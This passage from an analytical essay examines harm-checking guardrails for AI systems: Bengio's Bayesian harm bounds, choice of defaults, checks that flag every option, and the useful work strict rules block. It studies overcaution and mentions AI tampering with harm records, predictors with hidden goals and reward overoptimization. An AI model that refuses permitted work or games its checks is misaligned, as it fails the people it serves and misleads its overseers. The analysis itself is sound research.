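The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. Bengio describes this as assuming a "sufficiently broad prior" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a summary of the work.

If the true theory is missing, more data may not help. In an example from the paper, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, but the only candidate theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount, say 70% to 30%. The two theories are equally wrong, and the posterior swings between them forever, at times putting almost all its weight on one or the other. If heads means harm, the true risk is 50%. But however small $\alpha$ is, the evidence will infinitely often favour tails strongly enough that the theory favouring heads drops out of the set and the guardrail puts the risk at 30%.

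Adding theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but each gets a smaller share of the prior, so $\alpha$ has to be smaller too. With a million equally likely theories and a $\delta$ of 0.05, $\alpha$ has to be below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Adding theories also makes it more likely that an action is dangerous according to at least one surviving theory.

A second theorem gives a bound that doesn't require choosing a set of theories. The bound is the largest product of any theory's posterior and its harm estimate, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In the bandit, this division multiplies the product by more than 20,000. A single theory with a posterior of 1 in 10,000 that gives harm a probability of 1 therefore pushes the bound above 2, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1.

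Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to compute the set for realistic theories, which they expect to be much harder than computing posteriors. They hope neural networks can do the estimating, but then the agent might learn to exploit the networks' mistakes. Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output violates a policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permissible ones.

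### Why outcome data cannot choose between defaults

The same guardrail could use defaults as its candidates. This is compatible with the paper, which assumes that people may specify harm in ordinary language and that the posterior covers different interpretations of what they wrote. An interpretation could include a default.

But evidence removes a theory only when the theory predicts the evidence badly, and a default need not predict anything. Take the hospital again and suppose that we are sure of the medical model. One hypothesis is that the right default is no treatment, and the other is that it is treatment 1. Both give the same probability to every recovery and every death, so each new patient record multiplies their weights by the same number. If $A$ and $B$ are the two hypotheses and $D$ is the data, then

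$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If we begin with equal weights, we still have equal weights after a million patients. We can confirm from the records that withholding treatment does harm of 0.30 compared with treatment 1, but not that treatment 1 is the right thing to compare it with.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a different problem, that an AI system might tamper with the records of harm. One hypothesis is that the data show harm when harm has occurred, and another is that they show harm when someone has recorded it. The two make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. If the recording fails, the data favour the second hypothesis, even though the first describes what people care about.

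The proposed solution is to keep both hypotheses. With a small enough $\alpha$, both very probably stay in the set until the first failure. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any misleading data exist.

This works for defaults too, up to a point. Outcome data can't eliminate one default in favour of another, so if the correct default has a high enough prior, it remains a candidate and the any-default rule takes it into account. But wrong defaults can remain for the same reason. In the bandit, experience can gradually reduce false alarms by eliminating false theories, but false alarms caused by a wrong default continue for as long as the check runs.

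The prior also matters more here than it does for theories that make different predictions, where evidence can correct a bad prior as long as the true theory's prior isn't zero. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.05 and we give "treatment 1 is the default" a prior of 3% and "no treatment is the default" the remaining 97%. The first hypothesis starts outside the set, and no amount of patient data can bring it in.

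Combining theories and defaults makes the guarantee harder to meet. If each candidate in the bandit paired a reward vector with one of three equally weighted defaults, there would be 3,072 candidates, and $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.000016. The guarantee also assumes that one of the defaults is correct. If a dispute about defaults has no correct answer, there is no true probability of harm for the guardrail to bound. The guardrail can still show that an action is unlikely to be harmful by the standard of any default in the set.

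Data can leave the amount of harm open even when everyone agrees on the default. Suppose a trial shows that 80% of patients survive on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 2. No patient can take both, so the trial doesn't show whether the same people would die on each. If they would, neither treatment does any harm compared with the other. If no patient would die on both, the harm is 0.20. The figure of 0.16 comes from the treatment model's assumption that patients' traits are independent. Theories that differ only on this point predict the same trial results, so the results also leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. A study of what makes patients resistant or allergic might distinguish between them.

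### Human judgments as evidence

We could use a different kind of data in the check, such as what people say about particular cases. Suppose that 80% of reviewers would call withholding treatment harmful if the right default is treatment 1, and 10% would if it is no treatment. The two defaults now predict different responses. If we start with equal weights and three independent reviewers all call it harmful, the odds for treatment 1 rise to 512 to 1.

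The cases must be chosen well. Asking about treatment 2 would tell us little, because it is harmful compared with either default. We could learn more from actions on which the defaults disagree, which are also the cases that a three-way check refers to a person.

The calculation assumes that reviewers' answers depend on which default is right. But hospital staff might give the same answers whatever the right default was, because they are used to defending their procedures. If so, the answers are equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds remain even. As with recorded harm, "treatment 1 is the right default" and "people say that treatment 1 is the right default" predict the same answers as long as people judge well, and we can't tell from the answers whether they do.

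How much this matters depends on the dispute. The default for a restaurant tip comes from what waiters can expect, so asking enough waiters and customers would probably settle it. In the brain scan case, the family and the hospital disagree about which comparison is fair. If a survey found that 60% of people side with the family, a check could use that figure as a weight, but someone would still have to decide whom to survey and why a majority should settle the matter.

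Demonstrations are another source of evidence. To reduce overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor show the agent harmless behaviour. A doctor who withholds treatment from a patient near death would show that withholding it isn't always harmful, provided the doctor is a good judge of what counts as harm.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI that would learn from people's statements without assuming they are true. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a contested claim enters the training data only as a record of who said what. If a doctor says that withholding treatment harmed a patient, the system would learn that the doctor said so and then estimate whether the claim is true.

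LawZero wants to build a system that understands the world without preferring any outcome. Its research page lists as a design principle that scientific theories describe what is and don't prescribe what ought to be, which fits the difference between theories and defaults well. The system might accurately predict what the family and the hospital would each say about the missed tumour, and for tips such predictions might be all we need. But in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, their case for the system's safety, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that the system might not converge on the moral truth even if there is one.

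### A later guardrail with one default

The 2026 paper also describes a guardrail, and this one has a built-in default, which is to withhold the answer. The predictor is the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. Before releasing an answer from the predictor, the guardrail checks how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harmful event, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

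The measure is the increase in log-odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the probability from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds and adds 0.70 to their natural logarithm, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The same increase in probability therefore counts for much more when the event is rare than when it is about as likely as not.

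This guardrail uses a posterior probability that averages over different interpretations of "harm", much like the weighted average in the bandit experiment. In the committee analogy, the members now vote instead of following the most worried member. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimate. They also point out that many releases could each pass the check but together greatly increase risk, so the limit for a whole deployment needs its own analysis.

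Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Under stated assumptions, they argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such coordination. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the predictor as a way to monitor other AI systems, but notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection to an earlier version of the proposal, that it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as that system.

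People still have to specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision for humans and don't try to resolve it. They do set the default, which is to release nothing. That is sensible for a system that answers questions, as long as silence is safe. But if someone asks which antidote to take for a poison, silence could be the most dangerous response, and this check can never flag it. They recognize that their threshold needs a separate analysis when withholding an answer carries risk. They add that a guardrail that vets actions needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on, and someone has to choose one for each application.

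## When every option is flagged, including doing nothing

A check needs a fallback because it can flag every option. It can flag even doing nothing when one of the candidate defaults would have helped someone. In the treatment model with three defaults and no tolerance for harm, the any-default rule flagged both treatments and the option of withholding them.

### When the any-default rule flags everything

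Suppose an AI system can take any action in a set $A$, each of these actions is also a candidate default, and the check allows no harm. Let a state $s$ include everything that determines how each action would turn out, such as whether a patient is robust, resistant or allergic. Let $u_a(s)$ be the person's utility if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected harm of $a$ relative to a default $d$ is the average of $\max\{0,\,u_d(s)-u_a(s)\}$ over the states.

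The papers on harm discussed so far do not state when this rule flags everything, but the condition is easy to derive. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. So $a$ passes if and only if

$$u_a(s)\ge u_d(s)\quad\text{for every } d\in A \text{ and every state } s \text{ with positive probability.}$$

The rule permits an action only if no other action would be better for the affected person in any possible state. If no action meets this condition, the rule flags every action.

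Two kinds of patient are enough for every option to be flagged. In the treatment model, 10% of patients are robust but allergic, and of the three options only treatment 2 kills them. Another 16% survive only on treatment 2. So one of these groups dies whatever the doctor does. The size of the groups doesn't matter. If only one patient in a million needed treatment 2 to survive, the rule would still flag the other two options.

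When an action affects several people, the rule can flag every option even if the outcomes are certain. Suppose a hospital has two poisoned patients and one dose of the antidote, and the rule counts harm to each patient separately. Giving the dose to either patient harms the other, and giving it to neither harms both.

Finding out more before acting can help. If a quick, harmless test detects the allergy, the doctor can give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else. This policy saves 96% of patients, and nothing could save the other 4%, so the policy passes the check even if every available action is a default. But if waiting for the result kills some patients who would have lived on immediate treatment, the check flags this policy too.

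### Raising the tolerance

A check that tolerates some harm flags everything only if each action's largest expected harm is above the tolerance $t$:

$$\min_{a\in A}\;\max_{d\in A}\;h_d(a)>t.$$

In the treatment model, the left-hand side is 0.16, so a tolerance of 0.16 lets both treatments through.

If utility runs from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.5 always permits at least one action. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the action with the highest expected utility has an expected benefit at least as large as its expected harm, relative to any default. The two add up to the average gap between the action's utility and the default's, which can't exceed 1, so the harm is at most 0.5. But a tolerance this high is useless, because it would permit the lethal dose, whose expected harm is exactly 0.5 when the only default is no treatment.

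There is no such limit if harm means the share of people who end up worse off. Sawant and Stensrud show how high this share can be with an invented tuberculosis clinic. They rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) and use the rank as the utility.

| Option | Outcomes, with their ranks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
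| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The trials provide these totals, but not the share of patients who do better on one option than on another. We can only narrow that share to a range.

- **Strong antibiotics against no treatment.** Strong antibiotics are better for the half of patients who recover on them, because nobody recovers untreated. They are also better for anyone who would die untreated but develops resistant disease instead. That could be nobody or as many as 1/6 of patients, so strong antibiotics are better for between 1/2 and 2/3.
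- **Weak antibiotics against strong ones.** Weak antibiotics are better for the half who would develop extensively drug-resistant disease on strong ones. They are also better for anyone who would recover on both, because they have no side effects. That is again at most 1/6 of patients, so the range is again 1/2 to 2/3.
- **No treatment against weak antibiotics.** Weak antibiotics are better only for the 1/6 who would die untreated and the 1/6 who recover on weak antibiotics. These may be the same people or different people, so no treatment is better for between 2/3 and 5/6.

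Because of these ranges, any tolerance below one half flags all three options. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are independent, the tolerance has to be at least 7/12, or about 58%, before any option passes. At that tolerance, the check would let a clinic make more than half of its patients worse off, so it would give little protection against harm.

Measuring harm by the number of ranks lost doesn't help the clinic either. With independent outcomes, the largest expected harm of each option is 5/6 of a rank. A tolerance below 5/6 flags all three options, and a higher one flags none.

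With more options, the share can come close to 100%. Suppose there are ten drugs and ten equally common types of patient. Type 1 patients do best on drug 1, next best on drug 2, and so on, with drug 10 last. Type 2 patients do best on drug 2, then on drug 3, and so on, with drug 1 last. The pattern continues in a circle. Drug 2 is then worse than drug 1 for every type except type 2. Each of the other drugs is also worse than the one before it for nine types out of ten, counting drug 10 as the one before drug 1. Even a tolerance of 89% would flag all ten drugs.

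Sawant and Stensrud would choose the option with the highest average utility. The three options tie here only because they used the ranks as utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best, with an average of 6. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment is best, with an average of about 6.7. Suitable values can put the three options in any order, so average utility can break the tie only after someone decides how much worse each outcome is than the next.

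### Russian roulette

A check could also weigh harms against benefits and count harms more heavily. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) objected that this can rule out an obvious improvement. A player has to fire a gun with one bullet in six chambers, but may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven. Switching reduces the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

If the outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that the player would die with the first gun and survive with the second, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. Suppose that saving a life counts as 0.5 and causing a death as −1. The value of switching is then

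$$0.5\times\tfrac{6}{42}-\tfrac{5}{42}=-\tfrac{1}{21},$$

so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. The same happens whenever causing a death counts more than 1.2 times as much as saving a life. The rule that Richens and colleagues recommend gives this result too, if the six-chamber gun is the default and the aversion to harm, $\lambda$, is above 0.2. An any-default check with no tolerance simply flags both guns.

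Gelman and Mikhaeil solve this by averaging over the cylinder's possible spins before comparing the guns. The spin is not a trait of the player, so they compare the chance of surviving with each gun, 5/6 or 6/7. By this comparison, switching to the gun with the 6/7 chance is better for everyone.

They contrast this with a snakebite. One antidote fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh with a different, independent condition. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns, but now particular people would die because of the switch, so a doctor might have a reason to refuse it. A third example, which is harder to classify, involves a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6 and could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. The numbers are fixed but unrelated to anything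 relevant about the customers, so treating the loss as random could make sense. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right model depends on why we care about harm.

The facts are the same whether we average first or compare first. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the outcomes as independent on both interpretations. *Rejoinder to “Perspectives on ‘harm’ in personalized medicine”* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) discusses a similar contrast between counterfactual harm, which depends on predicting how each individual would respond, and interventionist harm, which depends only on what experiments can show.

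When only one person is affected, a check that averages first never flags every option, because the action with the highest expected utility always passes. But it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, since each saves 80% of patients.

### Whether extra weight on harm is coherent

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend giving harm extra weight. They apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or require cash bail. Of those released, 5/6 avoid rearrest before trial, compared with 6/7 of those on bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who is especially reluctant to cause harm through state coercion might reasonably choose release, even though the same weights seem absurd in the roulette case.

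Economists usually call preferences coherent if they satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. One axiom is that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Gelman and Mikhaeil had pointed out that preferences can violate these axioms when utilities depend on what might have happened. As their main result, Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences do satisfy the axioms if we describe each option more fully, as an action together with what would have happened under every alternative. "Strong antibiotics instead of no treatment" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" then count as different options, so the preferences in the clinic example no longer form a circle.

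The clinic still has to prescribe something, and Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways to get from these full descriptions to a choice:

- A **menu-dependent** comparison considers only the options currently on offer. Taking the clinic's options two at a time in this way produces the circle. Koch and colleagues adapt earlier results about regret to show when such pairwise comparisons are certain to avoid circles. Any part of the utility that depends on both outcomes must be the same whichever option one picks, so that it cancels out.
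- A **context-dependent** comparison scores each option against a fixed list, which may include options that are not on offer. The scores can't form a circle, but the order of two options may depend on what else is on the list.

In the treatment model, when the candidate set of defaults contains only no treatment and treatment 1, the largest harm from treatment 1 is smaller than the largest harm from treatment 2. Adding treatment 2 to the set makes the two largest harms equal.

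Koch and colleagues also criticize the proposal to average first. Several formulas give the same roulette weights when each outcome is certain, but they differ when we put in survival probabilities. One favours the seven-chamber gun, and another gives −1/21 again. The first formula just picks the gun with the higher chance of survival, so the extra weight on harm has no effect.

This is a good defence of people who care more about causing harm than about preventing it, because it shows that their preferences can be coherent. It helps less when a check flags every option. A coherent ranking has a best option, but a check with no tolerance may flag that one too. The axioms also don't determine how much weight to give harm or which options to list, and Koch and colleagues leave such choices to the decision-makers.

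Trials also can't reveal average harm, because harm depends on how the same patient would have done under two options. A trial can reveal the average of a utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. In the tuberculosis clinic, suppose that making a patient worse off counts $w$ times as much as making one better off. Based on the trial data, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics is better if $w$ is 1 and worse if $w$ is above 2. If $w$ is between 1 and 2, the data aren't enough to determine which is better.

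### Older arguments about precaution

*The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil's blog post responding to Koch and colleagues, questions whether the medical maxim "first, do no harm" justifies giving harm extra weight at all. Mikhaeil reads the maxim as a commitment to each individual patient, not a formula for choosing treatments. The post quotes the physician Louis Lasagna, who warned that following the maxim literally would deny important therapy to everyone, because only inert remedies are certain to do no harm. Under the any-default rule, even an inert remedy is flagged as harmful if an effective drug is among the defaults.

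Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, a popular idea in environmental law. In its strong form, the principle requires the regulation of risky activities even without proof that they are likely to do significant harm. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein argues that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is proven safe endangers the patients it would have saved.

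Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign. In terms of defaults, they compare new activities with the status quo but don't compare the status quo with anything. Sunstein recommends considering the risks on all sides but doesn't propose a particular replacement for the principle.

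One answer is to use a weaker version of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter statement of Sunstein's argument, notes that the strong version isn't limited to serious threats. The weaker version's limit works like a tolerance for lesser threats, so it helps if at least one option poses no serious threat. If acting and waiting could both be disastrous, someone still has to weigh one against the other.

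### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that two widely held beliefs imply that we should do as little as possible. The first is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the second is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide equal benefits.

MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of a drive to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other people, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child will affect many other people, causing some fatal accidents and preventing others, and the effects grow from one generation to the next. We have no reason to expect more benefits than harms. Suppose the drive eventually causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand, and causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The drive is then as bad as failing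 to save a thousand people, and the benefit of getting groceries can't make up for that. They compare the drive to rolling magic dice for a one-dollar prize, when the roll will either kill someone or save someone.

This argument permits inaction because inaction only allows harm rather than causing it. A check whose only default is inaction also permits it. Sunstein's argument rules out even inaction, and so does a check whose defaults also include helpful actions.

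MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion absurd and discuss several ways to avoid it. One is to say that the drive was as likely to benefit any particular person as to harm them, so nobody could reasonably object beforehand. Like Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution, this averages before comparing. MacAskill and Mogensen reject it because of a case from the philosopher F. M. Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance with an on-board AI that won't let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. This ambulance may give everyone in the town a better chance of survival, but using it still seems wrong.

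We could also ignore effects that are too unlikely to foresee, but the threshold would have to depend on how bad the harm is as well as how likely it is. Even if we may ignore some tiny chance of killing one person, we can't ignore the same chance of killing a million. Expected harm takes account of both severity and likelihood.

Staying still can also do harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and your weight stops them from breathing, you kill them by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case special, so they aren't fully confident that their argument favours staying still.

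They prefer a different solution, which is to act for the sake of the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The long-run benefits might then be large enough to outweigh the long-run harms. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains that people who give extra weight to harms can still accept them if the benefits are large enough in proportion. But this solution makes morality very demanding, because it permits little except work to benefit the long-term future.

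### Naming a fallback

The simplest fix is to choose in advance an action that the system takes whenever the check flags every option, even though the check flags that action too. Someone then has to judge that this fallback is acceptable in every situation where the system might need it. That may be possible for a system with a narrow job, but it is much harder for a general assistant, which may have to drive a car one day and advise on a poisoning the next. Referring the decision to a person doesn't avoid this judgment, because the system still needs an acceptable fallback while it waits for an answer.

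If the fallback is the status quo, the choice can depend on which option was already in use. Suppose the tuberculosis clinic counts making a patient worse off more than five times as much as making one better off. It will then never switch, whichever of the three options it starts with, because even the switch with the strongest case, from weak antibiotics to no treatment, helps at most five patients for each one it harms. Three clinics with the same evidence and values could therefore keep using three different options forever.

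### Using fewer defaults

We could also remove defaults until something passes. This works well in the treatment model, because treatment 1 passes once treatment 2 is no longer a default. In the tuberculosis example, it fails at any tolerance below 1/6. With any two of the three defaults, the check still flags all three options. With only one default, only that default passes, so choosing it is the same as naming a fallback.

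The reason for removing a default also matters. If a bystander has no duty to treat a patient, that is a good reason to leave treatment out of the set. Wanting the check to approve something is a bad reason, and it leads to the mistake Sunstein describes, in which a rule seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. Removing a default therefore requires judging which comparisons the affected person is entitled to make.

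### Minimizing the worst harm

A system could choose the action whose largest expected harm is smallest, instead of checking each action against a threshold. This rule always selects an action. In the roulette example, the largest expected harm is 6/42 for the six-chamber gun and 5/42 for the seven-chamber gun, so the system picks the seven-chamber gun, which is safer. With two options, the rule always picks the one with the higher expected utility, because the difference between their expected harms equals the difference between their expected utilities.

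With three or more options, the choice can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient and three drugs:

| Drug | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Largest expected harm, A and B only | Largest expected harm, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | | 0.5 |

The rule selects A when only A and B are available, but selects B once C is added. This is the kind of context dependence that Koch and colleagues describe. The switch is not obviously a mistake, since C shows how much better the type 2 patients could do, and B is a compromise between the two types of patient. But it means whoever lists the options influences the choice.

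The rule also needs a common scale for comparing harms measured against different defaults. Because it always selects something, it can select a terrible action that is only slightly better than the rest. Someone still has to judge how much harm is too much for the system to act at all.

### Leaving rival proposals out of the candidate set

If every available action is a default, a system that thinks of more plans will have more of them flagged. Among a thousand plans, there will almost always be one that would have been better for someone in some state. A natural response is to stop using the system's proposals as defaults for one another. If a hospital's system proposes treatments 1 and 2, the check would compare each only with giving no treatment. With no tolerance for harm, treatment 1 then passes and treatment 2 does not. If several proposals pass, the system can choose among them by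 expected utility.

Withholding treatment is also something the system could propose. If we therefore leave it out of the defaults, the check has nothing to compare the treatments with, but if we keep it as the only default, the check can never flag it. In the tuberculosis clinic, keeping it as the only default would mean giving no treatment at any tolerance below 1/3, although one patient in six dies without treatment.

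Designers therefore have to sort the available actions into defaults and proposals, and make a proposal a default when it becomes standard care.

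## How much useful work a strict rule costs

A false alarm on a single step may matter little, but false alarms add up over a long task. Suppose a harmless task takes 20 steps, and each default raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, a check against one default passes the whole task without a flag about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). With five defaults and the any-default rule, the task has to pass 100 comparisons, so it gets through only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). For 90% of these tasks to pass, each default could raise a false alarm on only about 0.1% of steps.

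The correct default raises a false alarm only when the check gets the harm wrong. If one of the five defaults is correct and the check makes no errors in estimating harm against it, only the other four can raise false alarms, and 45% of the tasks pass.

### When defaults make the same mistakes

Defaults often produce errors on the same steps. For example, the comparisons with no treatment and with standard care may both rely on the same medical model, so a mistake in the model affects both. Suppose a shared mistake makes all five defaults produce a false alarm on 0.5% of steps, and each default also produces one by itself on another 0.5%. Each default still has a false alarm rate of about 1%, and the correlation between any two is about 0.5.

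| Steps in the task | One default | Five defaults, independent errors | Five defaults, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% pass | 78% pass | 86% pass |
| 20 | 82% | 37% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 5% |

With this much correlation, five defaults raise about as many false alarms as three independent ones.

Errors can also cluster by task. A starting-state default may flag every step in the care of a declining patient but nothing in ordinary office work. If each of five defaults flags every step in 1% of harmless tasks and nothing in the rest, at least 95% of these tasks pass, however long they are.

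*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors matter for a panel of AI models. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, at least one model would have been wrong on about 97% of pairs, and all nine on about 0.004%. The actual figures were 71% and 5.1%. Correlation therefore means that the any-default rule blocks less useful work than a calculation assuming independent errors suggests, but that the every-default rule is less reliable at preventing false alarms.

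The every-default rule also misses more harm. Suppose each of five defaults flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless steps, with independent errors.

| Rule | Harmless 20-step tasks flagged | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One default | 18% | 10% |
| Any of five | 63% | 0.001% |
| Majority of five | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| All five | Almost none | 41% |

A majority vote appears to lose almost no useful work here only because errors are assumed to be independent. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if errors had been independent. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

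If one AI model estimates the harm against every default, its errors are probably even more similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels, found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families.

### Experiments with a single default

No published experiment appears to test a harm check against a range of defaults, and the existing experiments on counterfactual harm use one default at a time. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), people classified images by choosing from a shortlist that a program drew up, and the default was a person choosing without the program's help. Every system that restricted people's choices did some harm compared with this default, because the shortlist sometimes left out the correct answer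 when the person would have chosen it unaided. A check with no tolerance for harm would therefore have blocked all of these systems, even with a single default. The paper also found a trade-off between harm and accuracy.

The closest evidence on how much useful work is lost by using several standards at once comes from research on scoring AI answers, on human safety ratings and on chatbots that refuse harmless requests.

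### Trusting the most pessimistic scorer

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers according to how much people would probably like them. A system trained to get high scores tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This resembles the any-default rule, since an answer gets a high score only if every reward model scores it highly.

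*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared picking an AI system's answers by the lowest score from five small reward models with picking them by the average score. The system wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and a much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data to imitate disagreement between people, picking by average score led to overoptimization, but picking by lowest score did not. They warned that using the lowest score can reduce performance because it is so conservative, but in their reinforcement learning tests it always did at least as well as a single reward model.

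Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found less benefit. Taking the lowest score was "inferior to the alternatives" overall, although the differences were small and the more cautious methods did slightly better with small models on one summarization task. On that task, summaries chosen by one of the largest reward models tested beat the system's unselected summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five such models raised this to 87.3% if they differed only in the last stage of training, and to 90% if they also differed in the first. Making the models differ more therefore helped more than making the rule stricter.

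No rule helped when all the reward models made the same mistake. In one test, about half of the system's answers ended up as lists because every reward model favoured them, although lists made up only about 8% of answers in the human preference data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that such a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. They also give an upper limit on how much quality a system can lose by searching for the highest average score. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises it by about 41%. By the same reasoning, an AI system that searches many plans for one that passes a harm check may find a plan whose harm all the comparisons underestimate.

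There are also compromises between the average and the extreme. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers both. With the sign reversed so that it measures harm, it becomes

$$H_\beta(a)=\beta\,\log\sum_{d\in D} w_d\,e^{h_d(a)/\beta}.$$

$H_\beta$ is close to the weighted average when $\beta$ is very large, and close to the largest harm when $\beta$ is near zero. In the treatment model, withholding treatment has harms of 0, 0.30 and 0.40 against the three defaults. With equal weights, $H_\beta$ is 0.25 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.32 when $\beta$ is 0.1, compared with an average of 0.23 and a maximum of 0.40. A designer can choose how much influence the strictest default has by setting $\beta$.

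Researchers still use the lowest score, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, which works if the penalty stays small for typical ones. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on existing data can make a system exploit its reward model more when it later learns from new answers.

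These results are mildly encouraging for strict rules, but they don't cover the main drawback, which is that a harm check can block every answer. The system in these results still picks one, however pessimistic the scores are. Reward models also all try to estimate the same thing, so averaging them can cancel out errors, whereas two defaults can disagree even when neither contains an error.

### When one rater is enough

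Datasets in which several people rate each item come closer to capturing a disagreement about standards. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) asked people with disabilities to judge AI responses to questions about disability. Two raters judged each of 525 responses and disagreed about 143 (27%). A fifth rater decided those cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe. We can use these figures to calculate how strict each rule would be. The last two columns assume that the fifth rater was right about the disputed responses and that the two original raters were right about the rest.

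| Rule | Responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rater objects | 40.0% | 21% | 0% |
| Both raters object | 12.8% | 0% | 46% |
| Fifth rater decides disputes | 23.6% | 0% | 0% |

The either-rater rule flags about three times as many responses as the both-raters rule. The assumption is debatable because the fifth rater was an expert in finding faults in AI systems, while the original raters knew more about living with a disability. The raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity, so how much useful work a strict rule loses also depends on the kind of harm.

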